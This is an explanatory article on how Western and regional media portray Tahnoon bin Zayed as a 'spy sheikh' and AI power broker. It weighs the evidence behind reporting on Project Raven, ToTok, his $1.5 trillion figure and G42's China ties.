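# Press portrayals of Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's "spy sheikh", as an AI power broker

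## Who Tahnoon is and where the "spy sheikh" label comes from

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, born in 1968, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven Gulf monarchies, and a younger brother of its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. He also chairs the country's main artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Since 2023 Western newspapers have portrayed him as a spy chief who decides where the Gulf's AI money goes, and many now call him the "spy sheikh". This portrayal matters beyond the press because officials and legislators in Washington have been debating during the same period whether the UAE is a safe partner for advanced American technology, and Tahnoon negotiates for the UAE.

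Tahnoon became deputy national security adviser in March 2013 and national security adviser in February 2016, under a decree of then-president Sheikh Khalifa. According to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*, a July 2026 profile, the adviser reports directly to the chairman of the Supreme Council for National Security, and his brief covers food supply, energy independence and technology as well as conventional security. In March 2023 his brother made him a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, the emirate that holds most of the federation's oil. The profile contains some errors (it still lists him as chairman of ADQ, a state fund that Abu Dhabi folded into another in January 2026), but it relies on the official decrees for the two appointments.

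Tahnoon appears in AI news mostly because of two companies, G42 and MGX. G42, founded in Abu Dhabi in 2018, develops AI and runs cloud computing services. MGX is an investment fund for AI and related technology. According to the UAE Embassy (2024) in Washington, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council launched MGX in March 2024, with G42 and the state investor Mubadala as founding partners. Tahnoon chairs the council, which sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy, as well as G42 and MGX. He also advises the president on security.

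The best AI chips are American designs, and US export controls require a government licence to sell them to certain countries, including the UAE. Those controls made chip sales to buyers like G42, which had used Chinese suppliers, a matter for security officials in Washington. AI companies also need more capital than most investors can offer, and Tahnoon oversees funds and firms that journalists commonly value at $1.5 trillion.

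### Project Raven

The "spy" half of the nickname draws on older stories that had little to do with AI. In January 2019 Reuters published *Inside the UAE's secret hacking team of American mercenaries*, about a programme known internally as Project Raven. More than a dozen former US intelligence operatives had worked from a converted mansion in Abu Dhabi, breaking into phones and computers for the Emirati government. Their targets included suspected militants, foreign officials, journalists and human rights activists. One tool, Karma, let the team break into an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything.

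Reuters had strong evidence for a story about a secret programme. It interviewed nine former members of the team and reviewed thousands of pages of project documents and emails. Eight asked for anonymity. The ninth, Lori Stroud, a former analyst at the US National Security Agency (NSA), spoke under her own name and said she had found the programme collecting information on Americans. Anwar Gargash, then the UAE's minister of state for foreign affairs, replied that his country had a "cyber capability" because it had to protect itself in a difficult region, and denied that it targeted US citizens or friendly countries. In September 2021 three former operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million between them to resolve US criminal charges over hacking work for the UAE, so the core of Reuters' account no longer depends on its interviewees' word.

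The link to Tahnoon is much weaker. Reuters tied the hacking to the Emirati state and to DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity firm that took the project over from an American contractor in 2016. Tahnoon was deputy national security adviser for part of the time Raven was running, and became national security adviser the year DarkMatter took over. Someone in that post probably knew about a hacking programme of this size, but that is an inference from his job and the dates. Writers who list Raven among Tahnoon's own deeds rely on this inference, even if they don't say so.

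### ToTok

A second investigation, eleven months later, led to people much closer to him. On 22 December 2019 the New York Times published *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It's Secretly a Spy Tool*, about ToTok, a free app for voice and video calls. Millions of people downloaded it within months. It appealed to people in the UAE because the authorities, who block internet calls on Skype, WhatsApp and FaceTime, had approved it. Unnamed American officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment told the newspaper that the Emirati government was using the app to track users' conversations, movements and contacts. Google removed ToTok from its app store on 19 December and Apple did the same on 20 December, after the Times asked them about it.

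That central claim is hard to check from outside, because the app did not need to contain anything malicious. Users gave it access to their microphone, location and other data when they installed it, as they do with most calling apps. Patrick Wardle, a former NSA hacker, analysed ToTok and wrote that it "simply does what it claims to do". The app's co-creator, Giacomo Ziani, quoted that line in its defence. The Associated Press pointed out in *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok* that Ziani left out Wardle's next sentence, about the "genius" of a mass surveillance operation that could work this way. Wardle's analysis is consistent with both spying and an ordinary chat app, so the claim that the state actually read the data rests on the word of the unnamed officials.

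The app's ownership is better documented, and company records link it to Tahnoon. In early January 2020, the Associated Press examined filings in Abu Dhabi's financial free zone with help from Bill Marczak, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies Emirati surveillance. ToTok's only registered shareholder was G42, then a new and little-known firm, whose sole listed director was a man Marczak identified as the public relations manager of Tahnoon's office. The sole director of Breej Holding, the developer named in Apple's store, was Tahnoon's adopted son. The sole director of another company, ToTok Technology, was an executive of Royal Group, Tahnoon's private holding company. The records of two of these firms vanished from the public database after suspicions about the app emerged, and reappeared once a reporter asked about them. A spokeswoman for the free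 zone blamed a "data migration" problem.

Those who responded to the allegations mostly denied different things. Ziani called the spying charge a "conspiracy" in an interview with the Dubai newspaper Khaleej Times (Kumar and Salim, 2019, *Free video calls app ToTok will be back on Google, Apple stores*). He told the Associated Press that ToTok did not collect conversations and that he had not known of any ties to Tahnoon. G42 said that it had no connection whatsoever to DarkMatter, and did not answer further questions. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had run a DarkMatter subsidiary called Pegasus for years, so G42's statement is narrower than it sounds, though his past role does not make it false. In a reply that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *Response from DarkMatter* (2020), DarkMatter denied any part in developing or distributing the app. Royal Group did not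 respond.

The government answered through its telecoms regulator, which said that Emirati law prohibits "any kind of data breach and unlawful interception" and that approved apps, including ToTok, must meet strict privacy standards. Zawya, a business news site, carried the statement, and The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported the same reply from the state news agency WAM. The accusation was that the state itself was listening, and neither the law nor the standards rule that out, because a state can make its own interception lawful.

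The ToTok evidence connects the app to Tahnoon's circle by name, which is considerably more than the Raven evidence does. One of Marczak's links is now official, since Tahnoon openly chairs G42. The filings don't show who, if anyone, ordered surveillance through the app, and retellings have tended to leave that out. In the introduction to an episode of Cybereason's *Malicious Life Podcast* with Marczak as its guest, every path from ToTok ends with "one very rich and powerful man". That is close to fair as a description of the directorships, but they don't establish who ran an intelligence operation.

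### From "spymaster" to "spy sheikh"

The press described Tahnoon as a spymaster before it called him the "spy sheikh". When he became chairman of Abu Dhabi's largest sovereign wealth fund in March 2023, Middle East Eye's *UAE security chief takes helm of Abu Dhabi's $700bn wealth fund* called him "the Emirati spymaster" in passing. The article, which was about finance and diplomacy, noted his trademark aviator sunglasses and described him shuttling between regional leaders and chairing a conglomerate, but it did not describe any spying. A year later, the nickname in circulation was about money. The Circuit's *Unlocking Access* (2024), an item on who controls access to him, introduced him as the "$1.5 trillion man".

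The earliest firmly dated use of "spy sheikh" is a Wall Street Journal headline of 26 February 2025, *The 'Spy Sheikh' Taking the AI World by Storm*. The newspaper wrote that Tahnoon is "sometimes called" this but did not say by whom. The wording implies that the phrase was already in use, perhaps among diplomats, bankers or other reporters, and an older printed example may well turn up. For now, nobody can trace it to a person who had dealt with him. *Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan*, an entry in LittleSis, a public database of powerful people, lists "spy sheikh" among his aliases, next to variant spellings of his name, but does not show when the alias was added.

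The label rests mostly on his job title. According to an article on Abu Dhabi's rise reposted by Bumfrey (2025), Tahnoon's reputation as a "secretive spy chief" comes from his post as national security adviser. That explanation is plausible, but it is also a reason to treat the label with caution. A national security adviser coordinates policy and advises a head of government or state, which in most countries is a different job from running an intelligence service, though the two can be closely linked in a small ruling family. The same writer added that Tahnoon had publicly positioned himself as the emirate's chief technology envoy, which is a visible role.

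After February 2025 the nickname began to appear in stories that weren't mainly about AI or espionage. The Journal used it again on 1 February 2026, in the headline *'Spy Sheikh' Bought Secret Stake in Trump Company*, over its report that Tahnoon had backed the purchase of 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm. In September, *Meet the Gulf ‘Spy Sheikh’ Backing Trump’s Insanely Corrupt Crypto Bank*, by the commentator Andrew Perez (2026) for the left-leaning American site Zeteo, said Tahnoon was "often called" the spy sheikh. The wording a year and a half earlier had been "sometimes", and there was still no indication of who used the name. Perez's item, headed "The 'Spy' Who Funded Me", mentions spying only in the nickname and Tahnoon's job title.

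In June 2026, two outlets covering Iran drew on the same Bloomberg report but chose different labels for Tahnoon in their headlines. Bloomberg had described him as a main architect of the UAE's turn from confrontation to diplomacy with Iran after that year's war. The Indian magazine The Week, in *Who is Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan?* (2026), put "spy sheikh" in its headline and presented him as a royal "known by his nickname". It also relayed a Reuters report, from unnamed sources, that the UAE had sent $3 billion to Tehran, a claim the Emirati foreign ministry called false. EnterpriseAM's *Abu Dhabi's USD 1.5 tn dealmaker is in the spotlight*, written for business readers in the UAE, covered the same diplomacy and quoted an academic who placed him among the "shrewd and pragmatic" figures in Emirati decision-making.

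Alongside the nickname, the press has kept using other spy terms for Tahnoon. In October 2026 the London-based site Middle East Monitor published *UAE spymaster who wants to ‘eliminate all threats’ seeks an iron grip* (2026), whose full headline specifies a grip on AI's future. In December the French newsletter Intelligence Online published *La fille du maître-espion d'Abu Dhabi étend son empire dans l'IA* (2026), on the growing technology business of Tahnoon's daughter. The newsletter calls him Abu Dhabi's "master spy" in the headline and the national security adviser in the summary beneath it.

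Emirati official media describe Tahnoon only by his formal titles. When he met Jonathan Powell, Britain's national security adviser, in November 2026, the Abu Dhabi state-owned daily Al-Ittihad, in *طحنون بن زايد يلتقي مستشار الأمن القومي البريطاني* (2026), introduced him as "His Highness", deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser. The Dubai daily Al Bayan gave him the same titles in the same order in *طحنون بن زايد يبحث مع مستشار الأمن القومي البريطاني توسيع التعاون* (2026), a report on widening cooperation between the two countries. Because both men are called national security advisers, they look like counterparts in this coverage.

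These titles are accurate but leave out a good deal. The opening lines of those two reports don't mention that the deputy ruler chairs G42 and MGX, or explain why a foreign government might care that one man holds both government and business roles. The nickname "spy sheikh" does convey that overlap, but calling him a spy states as fact the part of his career with the least public evidence.

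## The profiles of his money and access

Journalists have found far more evidence about Tahnoon's money than about any spying, and the long profiles of him concentrate on the money. Bloomberg published one in September 2023 and another in April 2024, the Wall Street Journal followed in February 2025, and the Guardian at the start of October 2026. All of them describe a man with so much say over Abu Dhabi's capital that people who want some of it have to go through him. The evidence for this varies a good deal between profiles, mostly because of who was willing to talk.

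Bloomberg's 2023 profile came six months after Tahnoon became chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), the emirate's largest state-owned investment fund. It portrayed him as a financier whose empire was drawing bankers and billionaires to the Gulf. The 2024 feature, by Ben Bartenstein, was about how to get a meeting with him. Bartenstein interviewed more than four dozen people, most of whom would not give their names, and Tahnoon did not respond. The Circuit retold the feature the same day and listed several of the gatekeepers Bartenstein had identified, including former Lebanese prime minister Saad Hariri, former British diplomat Bill Murray, and Sofia Abdellatif Lasky, who in practice ran Tahnoon's holding company.

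Those names make the feature more credible than its anonymous sourcing suggests, because each person could have denied the role. Bankers and founders who have tried to get a meeting are also good sources on access. They are less reliable on what Tahnoon decides once somebody gets a meeting, and because the financial community is small, dozens of people may be repeating the same few stories.

The Journal's reporters, Eliot Brown and Berber Jin, made a larger claim, that Tahnoon had become one of the most important funders of AI in the world. Their named sources included Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, Larry Fink, the chief executive of the asset manager BlackRock, and Gina Raimondo, who as US commerce secretary had pressed Tahnoon to choose between American and Chinese technology. All three had dealt with him directly, which made their accounts especially valuable in a profile of someone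 so private. But Smith and Fink were describing a business partner, since Microsoft had put $1.5 billion into G42 in April 2024, and BlackRock had joined Microsoft and MGX that September in a partnership to finance data centres. Raimondo had no money at stake, though a negotiator who has reached an arrangement has some reason to present the other side as dependable.

The Guardian's profile followed his career from security into AI. The London-based Arabic site Arabi21 covered the profile in *"رجل الظل" الإماراتي* (2026), whose headline calls him the Emirati "man of the shadows". The Albanian site Shqipmedia summarised it more fully in *Princi, spiunazhi dhe AI-ja* (2026). According to that summary, the Guardian reported that Tahnoon is investing in the chips, data centres, networks and energy that the whole AI industry needs, and that his careers in finance and national security overlap in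 AI. The profile also covered the UK, where companies linked to him have invested in health care, property and utilities.

The Guardian's named sources included Kid Peligro, who knew Tahnoon from a Californian jiu-jitsu academy in the 1990s, and Mira Al Hussein, an Emirati sociologist. Al Hussein said that local entrepreneurs complain in private that Tahnoon's companies and the state funds can squeeze them out of some sectors. This is a serious criticism about competition rather than surveillance, but it is second-hand because the entrepreneurs did not come forward.

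### Reporting on a man who gives almost no interviews

Tahnoon has given the media no extensive interviews, and many of the people who work with him have signed confidentiality agreements, according to Shqipmedia. Reporters therefore depend on people who are free to talk and see some benefit in it. Those who speak on the record are often business partners, who praise him. In May 2025 G42, which Tahnoon chairs, announced Stargate UAE, a very large data centre project, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and SoftBank. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that Tahnoon was "a true believer in AGI, and a dear personal friend" (quoted in The National, 2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) Altman may well mean this praise, but few chief executives would speak less warmly of a partner's chairman on a project that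 size.

There are few critics, and most speak anonymously or from outside the UAE's business world. Al Hussein also appears in EnterpriseAM's digest of Bloomberg's June 2026 report on Tahnoon's Iran diplomacy, this time with a fairly favourable judgement of Tahnoon. Few people are probably willing to be quoted, since the same academic appears in coverage of both his companies and his diplomacy.

Tahnoon's silence matters most when reporters try to explain his motives. Without his help, they can establish that MGX bought a stake in a company or that a founder flew to Abu Dhabi, but they can't as easily establish what he wanted from it. The day after the Journal's profile appeared, TBPN Digest's *Abu Dhabi's 'Spy Sheikh' deploys $1.4T fortune into AI* (2025) said that Tahnoon was spreading his investments because he viewed the AI market as overheated. That is a sensible reason to back several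 companies, but unless he has said so publicly, it is an associate's account of his thinking or a reporter's inference from the way MGX invests.

His silence also lets errors last, since subjects who talk to the press usually dispute wrong numbers. Tahnoon's failure to answer Bloomberg doesn't confirm anything in the feature, but it means nobody with full knowledge of the accounts has publicly corrected the figures newspapers attach to him.

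### The sunglasses, the jiu-jitsu and the chess computer

Without interviews, writers have repeated the same few personal details in their profiles. The newsletter Whale Hunting joked about this in *A Most Dangerous Spymaster*. It listed chess, cycling, a dark flotation chamber, sunglasses indoors, one meal a day and a belief that he can live to 150, and said they could only describe a "James Bond film villain". It also listed running "a Middle East spy agency", without noting that this is less well established than the cycling.

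The Journal attributed Tahnoon's sunglasses to an eye condition, as did Middle East Eye's *UAE spymaster's trip to US shows AI is in*, a report on his White House visit in March 2025. The glasses are not evidence of his character or policy, though a photograph of a security chief in dark glasses makes a headline about spies more striking.

Jiu-jitsu takes up more space. Shqipmedia, relaying the Guardian, reports that Tahnoon was a business student in San Diego in November 1993 when he watched Royce Gracie win the first Ultimate Fighting Championship on pay-per-view. He went to a local academy and introduced himself as "Ben". Peligro remembered him sitting in a corner, hardly speaking, and took him for the bodyguard or servant of a rich Englishman who sometimes came along. Tahnoon stayed after some classes to clean the mats. After more than a year he went home and took the academy's founder,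 Nelson Monteiro, with him. Peligro and his wife later received first-class tickets worth about $24,000 each, and they saw his father's face on the billboards and banknotes only when they arrived.

Other sources support the outline. Al Bustani (2023), in *Timeframe*, a history of the Abu Dhabi Combat Club for The National, also says Tahnoon trained under Monteiro, and credits him with founding the club and its grappling championship in 1998. *The BJJ Black Belt Sheikh*, on the martial-arts site BJJEE, tells the "Ben" story too, but says he joined the academy in 1995. The date matters less than how well the story of a prince under a false name suits a profile of a spy chief. But Tahnoon was then a student in his twenties who didn't want to be recognised, and he did not become deputy national security adviser until 2013.

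Tahnoon's experience with a chess computer helps to explain why he took on AI personally. He financed Hydra, a machine that combined ordinary processors with specially programmed chips, and in 2005 it beat Michael Adams, then Britain's leading grandmaster, by five and a half points to a half. He had therefore seen, long before G42 existed, that expensive hardware and hired specialists could outperform the best people at a difficult mental task. This does less to explain why the UAE wants an AI industry, since the country has oil revenue to invest and plentiful energy, and another adviser would probably have noticed both. Middle East Eye distorts the story by calling Tahnoon a "chess grand master", a title that the International Chess Federation awards to players rather than to people who finance chess computers.

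The Guardian found a related story from the late 1990s. According to Shqipmedia, Tahnoon was so keen to beat his brothers at the strategy game Age of Empires that he hired one of its developers to coach him. Along with Monteiro's move to Abu Dhabi and the Hydra project, this suggests a habit of finding the best foreign expert in a field and paying for their help. His AI companies have worked in a similar way with American firms. Still, many rich people hire experts, and nobody would have predicted G42 from the Age of Empires story.

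Profiles also repeatedly mention his meetings with Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The meetings are evidence of access, and MGX has also reportedly invested in Musk's AI company, xAI. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, is not among the AI stakes usually attributed to MGX, so his meeting with Tahnoon mainly shows that he thought Tahnoon worth meeting.

### The $1.5 trillion

The total wealth Tahnoon oversees is as familiar a detail in these profiles as his sunglasses, and it has had more influence on how people understand his role. Bloomberg's April 2024 feature gave the main components. ADIA and ADQ, a smaller state fund that Tahnoon then chaired, had more than $1.1 trillion between them, and his holding company, Royal Group, had close to $300 billion. Together they come to a little over $1.4 trillion, which headlines can reasonably round up.

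In February 2025 the Journal put the two state funds alone at $1.4 trillion, citing Global SWF, a firm that collects data on sovereign wealth funds. Adding Bloomberg's figure for Royal Group would bring the total to about $1.7 trillion, but most writers kept using $1.5 trillion. Some of the increase may be real growth, but ADIA does not publish the total value of its assets, so the largest item in every total is an outside estimate.

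Who owns the $1.5 trillion matters more than how the figure was rounded. ADIA's money belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. As chairman, Tahnoon can influence where the fund invests, but he can't sell it or leave it to his children. Royal Group is the only large component that could plausibly be called his own, and even its ownership is unclear. The Circuit described what it called Royal Holdings, apparently the same company, as "Abu Dhabi-owned". According to Shqipmedia's summary, the Guardian's profile treated the division between his personal wealth, the ruling family's and the state's as complicated. The $1.5 trillion therefore can't be used to work out Tahnoon's personal fortune.

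Many retellings said or implied that Tahnoon owns the money he supervises or is free to spend it. TBPN Digest called the Journal's $1.4 trillion a "fortune". At the technology site Futurism, Al-Sibai, in *This Emirati Prince Controls Four Times Elon Musk’s Wealth*, cited the Journal for $1.5 trillion "in wealth". The headline compares a total that is mainly public money with an implied $375 billion or so for Musk, most of it in shares he owns. The futurist and speaker Mark, in *The ‘Spy Sheikh’ Betting $1.5 Trillion on AI Domination*, wrote that Tahnoon had the whole sum "at his disposal".

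These writers can defend saying that Tahnoon "controls" the state funds. Abu Dhabi is a monarchy run by one family, the president is Tahnoon's brother, and no elected legislature examines the funds' accounts. A fund's legal owner may therefore matter less than the person its managers listen to. "Controls" is a fair word if the question is whom a technology company should approach for money.

ADQ's fate shows the limits of that defence. In January 2026 Abu Dhabi folded the fund into L'imad, which is chaired by the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed. An administrative decision was enough for Tahnoon to lose control of a fund with roughly $250 billion in assets, whereas a private fortune could not have been taken from him so simply. His authority over state money comes from appointments that the ruler can change.

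The merger should also have lowered the $1.5 trillion total. Without ADQ, the total is about $1.15 trillion using Bloomberg's 2024 figures, and about $1.45 trillion using the Journal's figure for the funds plus Royal Group. These results differ by more than ADQ's size, so any exact total is doubtful. But few writers seem to have redone the sum. EnterpriseAM still gave $1.5 trillion in June 2026. In October Shqipmedia, following the Guardian, connected Tahnoon with only one of the emirate's main sovereign funds but kept the same total. A copy of Wikipedia's *Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan (national security advisor)* gives a more plausible $1.3 trillion, but calls it a "business portfolio" that he manages, which again blurs state and private money. Writers probably kept the old number because it was familiar, though rising markets might have made up for the loss of ADQ.

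### The stakes in AI companies

Even a correct total would be a poor measure of how much Tahnoon can spend on AI, because these funds invest in many industries. For example, the day before Bloomberg published its feature on his gatekeepers, ADQ agreed to invest up to $500 million in Kenya, in areas such as food production, mining and logistics. The fund's managing director, Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi, announced the deal.

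MGX's funding is a better guide to how much Tahnoon can invest in AI than the $1.4 trillion that TBPN Digest said he was "deploying" across OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The same page reported that MGX would receive more than $50 billion, around 4% of that sum, from his own wealth and other Abu Dhabi sources. Fifty billion dollars is still enormous by the standards of technology funding, and it would let MGX make larger investments than almost any other backer of AI. A profile could therefore have made its case for his importance with that figure alone.

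Press accounts also differ on who holds the stakes. TBPN Digest's headline describes Tahnoon as backing OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* for The Intercept, calls Abu Dhabi a part-owner of Anthropic and asks how that fits with the company's warnings about repressive governments using AI. Biddle's wording is closer to how MGX began, since a state investor helped found it. It also directs the criticism at a government, while references to the "spy sheikh's" stake make the same investment sound like one man's scheme.

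Owning shares in an AI company alongside many other investors seldom brings control of it. Holding stakes in three rivals makes more sense for an investor who wants a return, and good relations with whichever company ends up ahead, than for one who hopes to steer a particular company. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic also all had other sources of money, so Mark's description of Tahnoon as an "AI kingmaker" goes too far if it rests on the stakes.

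Tahnoon has much more leverage over what AI companies build in the UAE. A company that wants a large data centre there needs land, electricity and government approval. The National described Stargate UAE as among the world's largest computing projects, and Tahnoon chairs both its local partner, G42, and the council that sets AI policy. Bloomberg's portrayal of him as a man outsiders must find a way to meet fits well here, and it doesn't depend on the $1.5 trillion.

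## The reporting on G42's ties to China

Tahnoon's influence over what AI companies build in the UAE depends on American chips, and therefore on whether Washington trusts G42. *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China*, by Mark Mazzetti and Edward Wong in the New York Times of 27 November 2023, reported that many US officials did not trust the company. The Biden administration was pressing G42 to break with Chinese companies, including Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer under US sanctions, which had supplied G42's infrastructure. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had raised the issue of G42 directly with Tahnoon.

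The officials behind the story spoke anonymously. Two of them, who were familiar with intelligence reports, said G42's Chinese partnerships could give the Chinese government the genetic data of millions of Americans. The Decoder, an AI news site, repeated this claim, the most alarming in the story. The fear had some basis, because G42 had worked with BGI, a Chinese genomics company, on a very large Covid testing centre during the pandemic. But the officials were warning of a possibility, not saying that China had obtained the data.

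The CIA had also compiled a classified profile of G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. Xiao was born in China, studied in Hawaii and was chief technology officer of the American software company MicroStrategy before moving to the UAE and joining DarkMatter, the firm that took over Project Raven. The profile's conclusions were not public, so its existence shows only that the agency was interested in him.

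Two days later, at a Fortune conference in Abu Dhabi, Xiao said he hadn't "finished reading" the story, according to *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (Gordon, 2023). He confirmed that he had given up his US citizenship to become an Emirati. He said G42 kept its American partners' data safe, but conceded that the company had less control once data or models reached its customers. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, had told the Times that G42 complied with all regulations and was working with Microsoft to replace a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware". G42 had therefore confirmed the commercial part of the story almost at once, but the intelligence remained in dispute and no outsider could check it.

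### The letter from Congress

On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about G42. He asked her to consider putting the company and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts what American firms can sell to those on it. He wanted an explanation by 2 February for any that she left off.

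Gallagher cited the Times article in his footnotes, which documents that the coverage reached Congress. He also credited The Wire China, a business magazine, with discovering that DarkMatter's subsidiary Pegasus had opened a company in Beijing with Xiao as executive director. The magazine had said it was unclear what the Beijing company did, but Gallagher's letter described it as part of a network that "materially" supported Chinese military programmes and human rights abuses. For that broader charge he relied on documents the committee had reviewed, which he did not identify. He also called DarkMatter a corporate affiliate of G42, which had said in 2020 that the two had no connection.

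The accusations grew again when the committee publicised the letter. Gallagher had written that a scientist with ties to G42 did Pentagon-funded research in California while enrolled in a Chinese recruitment programme. The committee said in its announcement, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), that he "stole millions of dollars" of that research.

In a statement carried by SpaceWar, a defence news site, G42 "categorically" denied the allegations about its "supposed connections to the Chinese government and their military industrial complex". The denial is compatible with what Al Kaissi had already admitted, since a company can buy Huawei's equipment without working for the Chinese army. The Times story had shaped what a congressional committee asked for, but the administration preferred to bargain, and the Commerce Department did not blacklist G42.

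### Microsoft's money and Huawei's equipment

In December 2023, before Gallagher wrote, Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," he said, and Fortune (2023) and many others repeated the quote. In the Wall Street Journal's 2025 profile of Tahnoon, Raimondo recalled telling him, "You have to choose." Microsoft made its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, and Brad Smith joined G42's board. The two companies accepted a binding security agreement drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

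Al Kaissi's statement shows that G42 was already replacing Chinese equipment with Microsoft's help when the Times story appeared. The story can look like the cause of the later events because they came so soon after it. Fortune (2024) accurately wrote that Microsoft's investment "followed" the story and that G42 announced the break with its Chinese suppliers "weeks later". Publicity may have hastened the announcement, but no document shows that it changed the decision, and the officials who wanted the change had been asking for it before they spoke to reporters.

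The same Fortune article reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, told an audience in June 2024 that the deal was a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei. Chhabra, Raimondo and Xiao all spoke on the record, so the claim that American pressure led G42 to change suppliers can now be supported without anonymous sources.

Accounts differ on how much equipment G42 removed. Its representatives told researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that it had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware. One representative admitted that a sizeable part of it had already lost much of its value. The Journal later reported a figure of $150 million for Huawei equipment. Both figures came from G42. They may measure different things, because the first covers all Chinese suppliers and may use purchase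 prices.

Microsoft officials gave some corroboration, saying that their staff had watched workers remove and discard Huawei machines, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. Microsoft had a stake in the deal's success, but inventing a site visit would have been a serious risk for a company that needed export licences. The CSIS researchers toured one data centre in late 2024 and found nothing to contradict what the companies told them about its security. The Emirati embassy had helped to arrange some of their meetings, and the UAE has funded CSIS, as Gamie (2026) pointed out in *Deep diplomacy*, an article for the critical site NoonPost. The CSIS paper is nonetheless fairly sceptical of Emirati promises.

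### The CIA officer in Abu Dhabi

On 19 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation by Joel Schectman, Aruna Viswanatha and Evan Gershkovich that put a CIA officer, Jonny Gannon, at the centre of this bargaining. It reported that the agency had sent him to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether the US could trust Tahnoon and G42 with its best chips. Gannon already held a headquarters post equivalent to a two-star general's. In Abu Dhabi he ran the CIA's station under cover as an embassy official.

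The Journal also dated the start of the story earlier. According to the Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*, a detailed summary of the Journal's investigation, the Commerce official Alan Estevez told Tahnoon in the spring of 2023 that the UAE would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. In June, Tahnoon came to the US and agreed to a list of demands that included an independent audit of G42. Estevez later concluded that the company was keeping its word, but others in the administration doubted it, and the White House turned to the CIA. Tahnoon had accepted the main demands about five months before the Times story came out, which undercuts the idea that the story forced G42 to act.

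William Burns, the CIA's director, introduced Gannon to Tahnoon as one of the Americans working on the release of hostages held by Hamas. The two got on well, partly because both practised Brazilian jiu-jitsu. Gannon also met Xiao many times, and they talked about Greek philosophy and expensive alcohol as well as G42. For more than six months he told Tahnoon what the company had to do to get American technology. When US intelligence found something that contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon hinted at it to G42 or the Emirati authorities, and the problem soon went away.

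These hints make the later evidence of G42's good behaviour harder to interpret. A company that learns what investigators have found can fix the problems, as Washington wanted, or hide them better, and either way they would disappear from view. G42 did offer Americans access to its data centres and staff, and inspections are a better safeguard than the word of a friendly intermediary. But a clean report is weaker evidence when the company has been tipped off, and the Times's readers in 2023 could not have known that G42 was about to get such help.

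The investigation also showed how divided Washington was. Supporters of the UAE on the National Security Council distrusted the CIA's analysts, so they asked Gannon for his personal view and gave him messages for Tahnoon. In June 2024 he flew back to Washington with Tahnoon on the Emirati royal family's Boeing 787. At Tahnoon's estate in McLean, Virginia, Xiao gave American officials a presentation on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and argued that the US could lose its lead if it did not work with G42. The officials began arguing with one another in front of the Emiratis. Seven months later DeepSeek's new model alarmed Silicon Valley, which made Xiao's warning seem more credible but did not show that working with G42 would preserve the US lead.

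This division should affect how people read the 2023 story. Officials who disclose classified worries to a newspaper often want to influence a decision, and the Times's sources may have belonged to the camp that opposed selling chips to G42. If so, their warnings could still have been accurate, but the "US intelligence" concerns the newspaper reported were one side of an argument inside the government, with a senior CIA officer on the other side.

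Critics told the Journal that Gannon had grown too close to the Emiratis and had helped Washington overlook signs of G42's continuing links with China, according to NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026), a summary by a Russian-language Israeli news site. Gamie counted more than 30 current and former officials among these critics, but that may be the total number of people the Journal interviewed, because the other summaries describe officials on both sides. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* gave the supporters' argument that withholding American technology from the UAE would drive it towards Beijing.

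Gannon left the CIA in 2025. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path To Advanced AI* reports that he still travels to the UAE and helps connect American companies with Emirati officials, and Gamie adds that he has courted G42 as a possible client. Brett McGurk, Biden's Middle East adviser and one of the officials Gannon had briefed, became an adviser to Cisco, which has joined the Stargate UAE project. Their later work gives both men a reason to defend the policy now, and anyone using their accounts should allow for that, though it doesn't prove that either man misjudged G42 while in government.

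The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) interpreted the investigation differently. In *无孔不入的间谍！* (roughly, "Spies who get in everywhere!"), it wrote that the CIA had intercepted communications and cultivated royals and executives but found only ordinary business between G42 and China. It added that G42 got its chips after replacing Chinese equipment with Cisco's, and called national security a pretext for unfair competition. The commercial argument has some merit, since American companies did gain from Huawei's removal. But the claim that the spies found only ordinary business conflicts with the Journal's report that they caught G42 contradicting its own assurances.

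### Huawei and the missiles

The most serious allegation against G42 came from the Financial Times, which reported on 25 October 2025 that US agencies had learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The newspaper cited people familiar with the intelligence, two of whom said the technology included software to optimise a missile's flight. US officials thought the technology would give Chinese pilots more time to target American aircraft in a war over Taiwan. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* relayed the main details.

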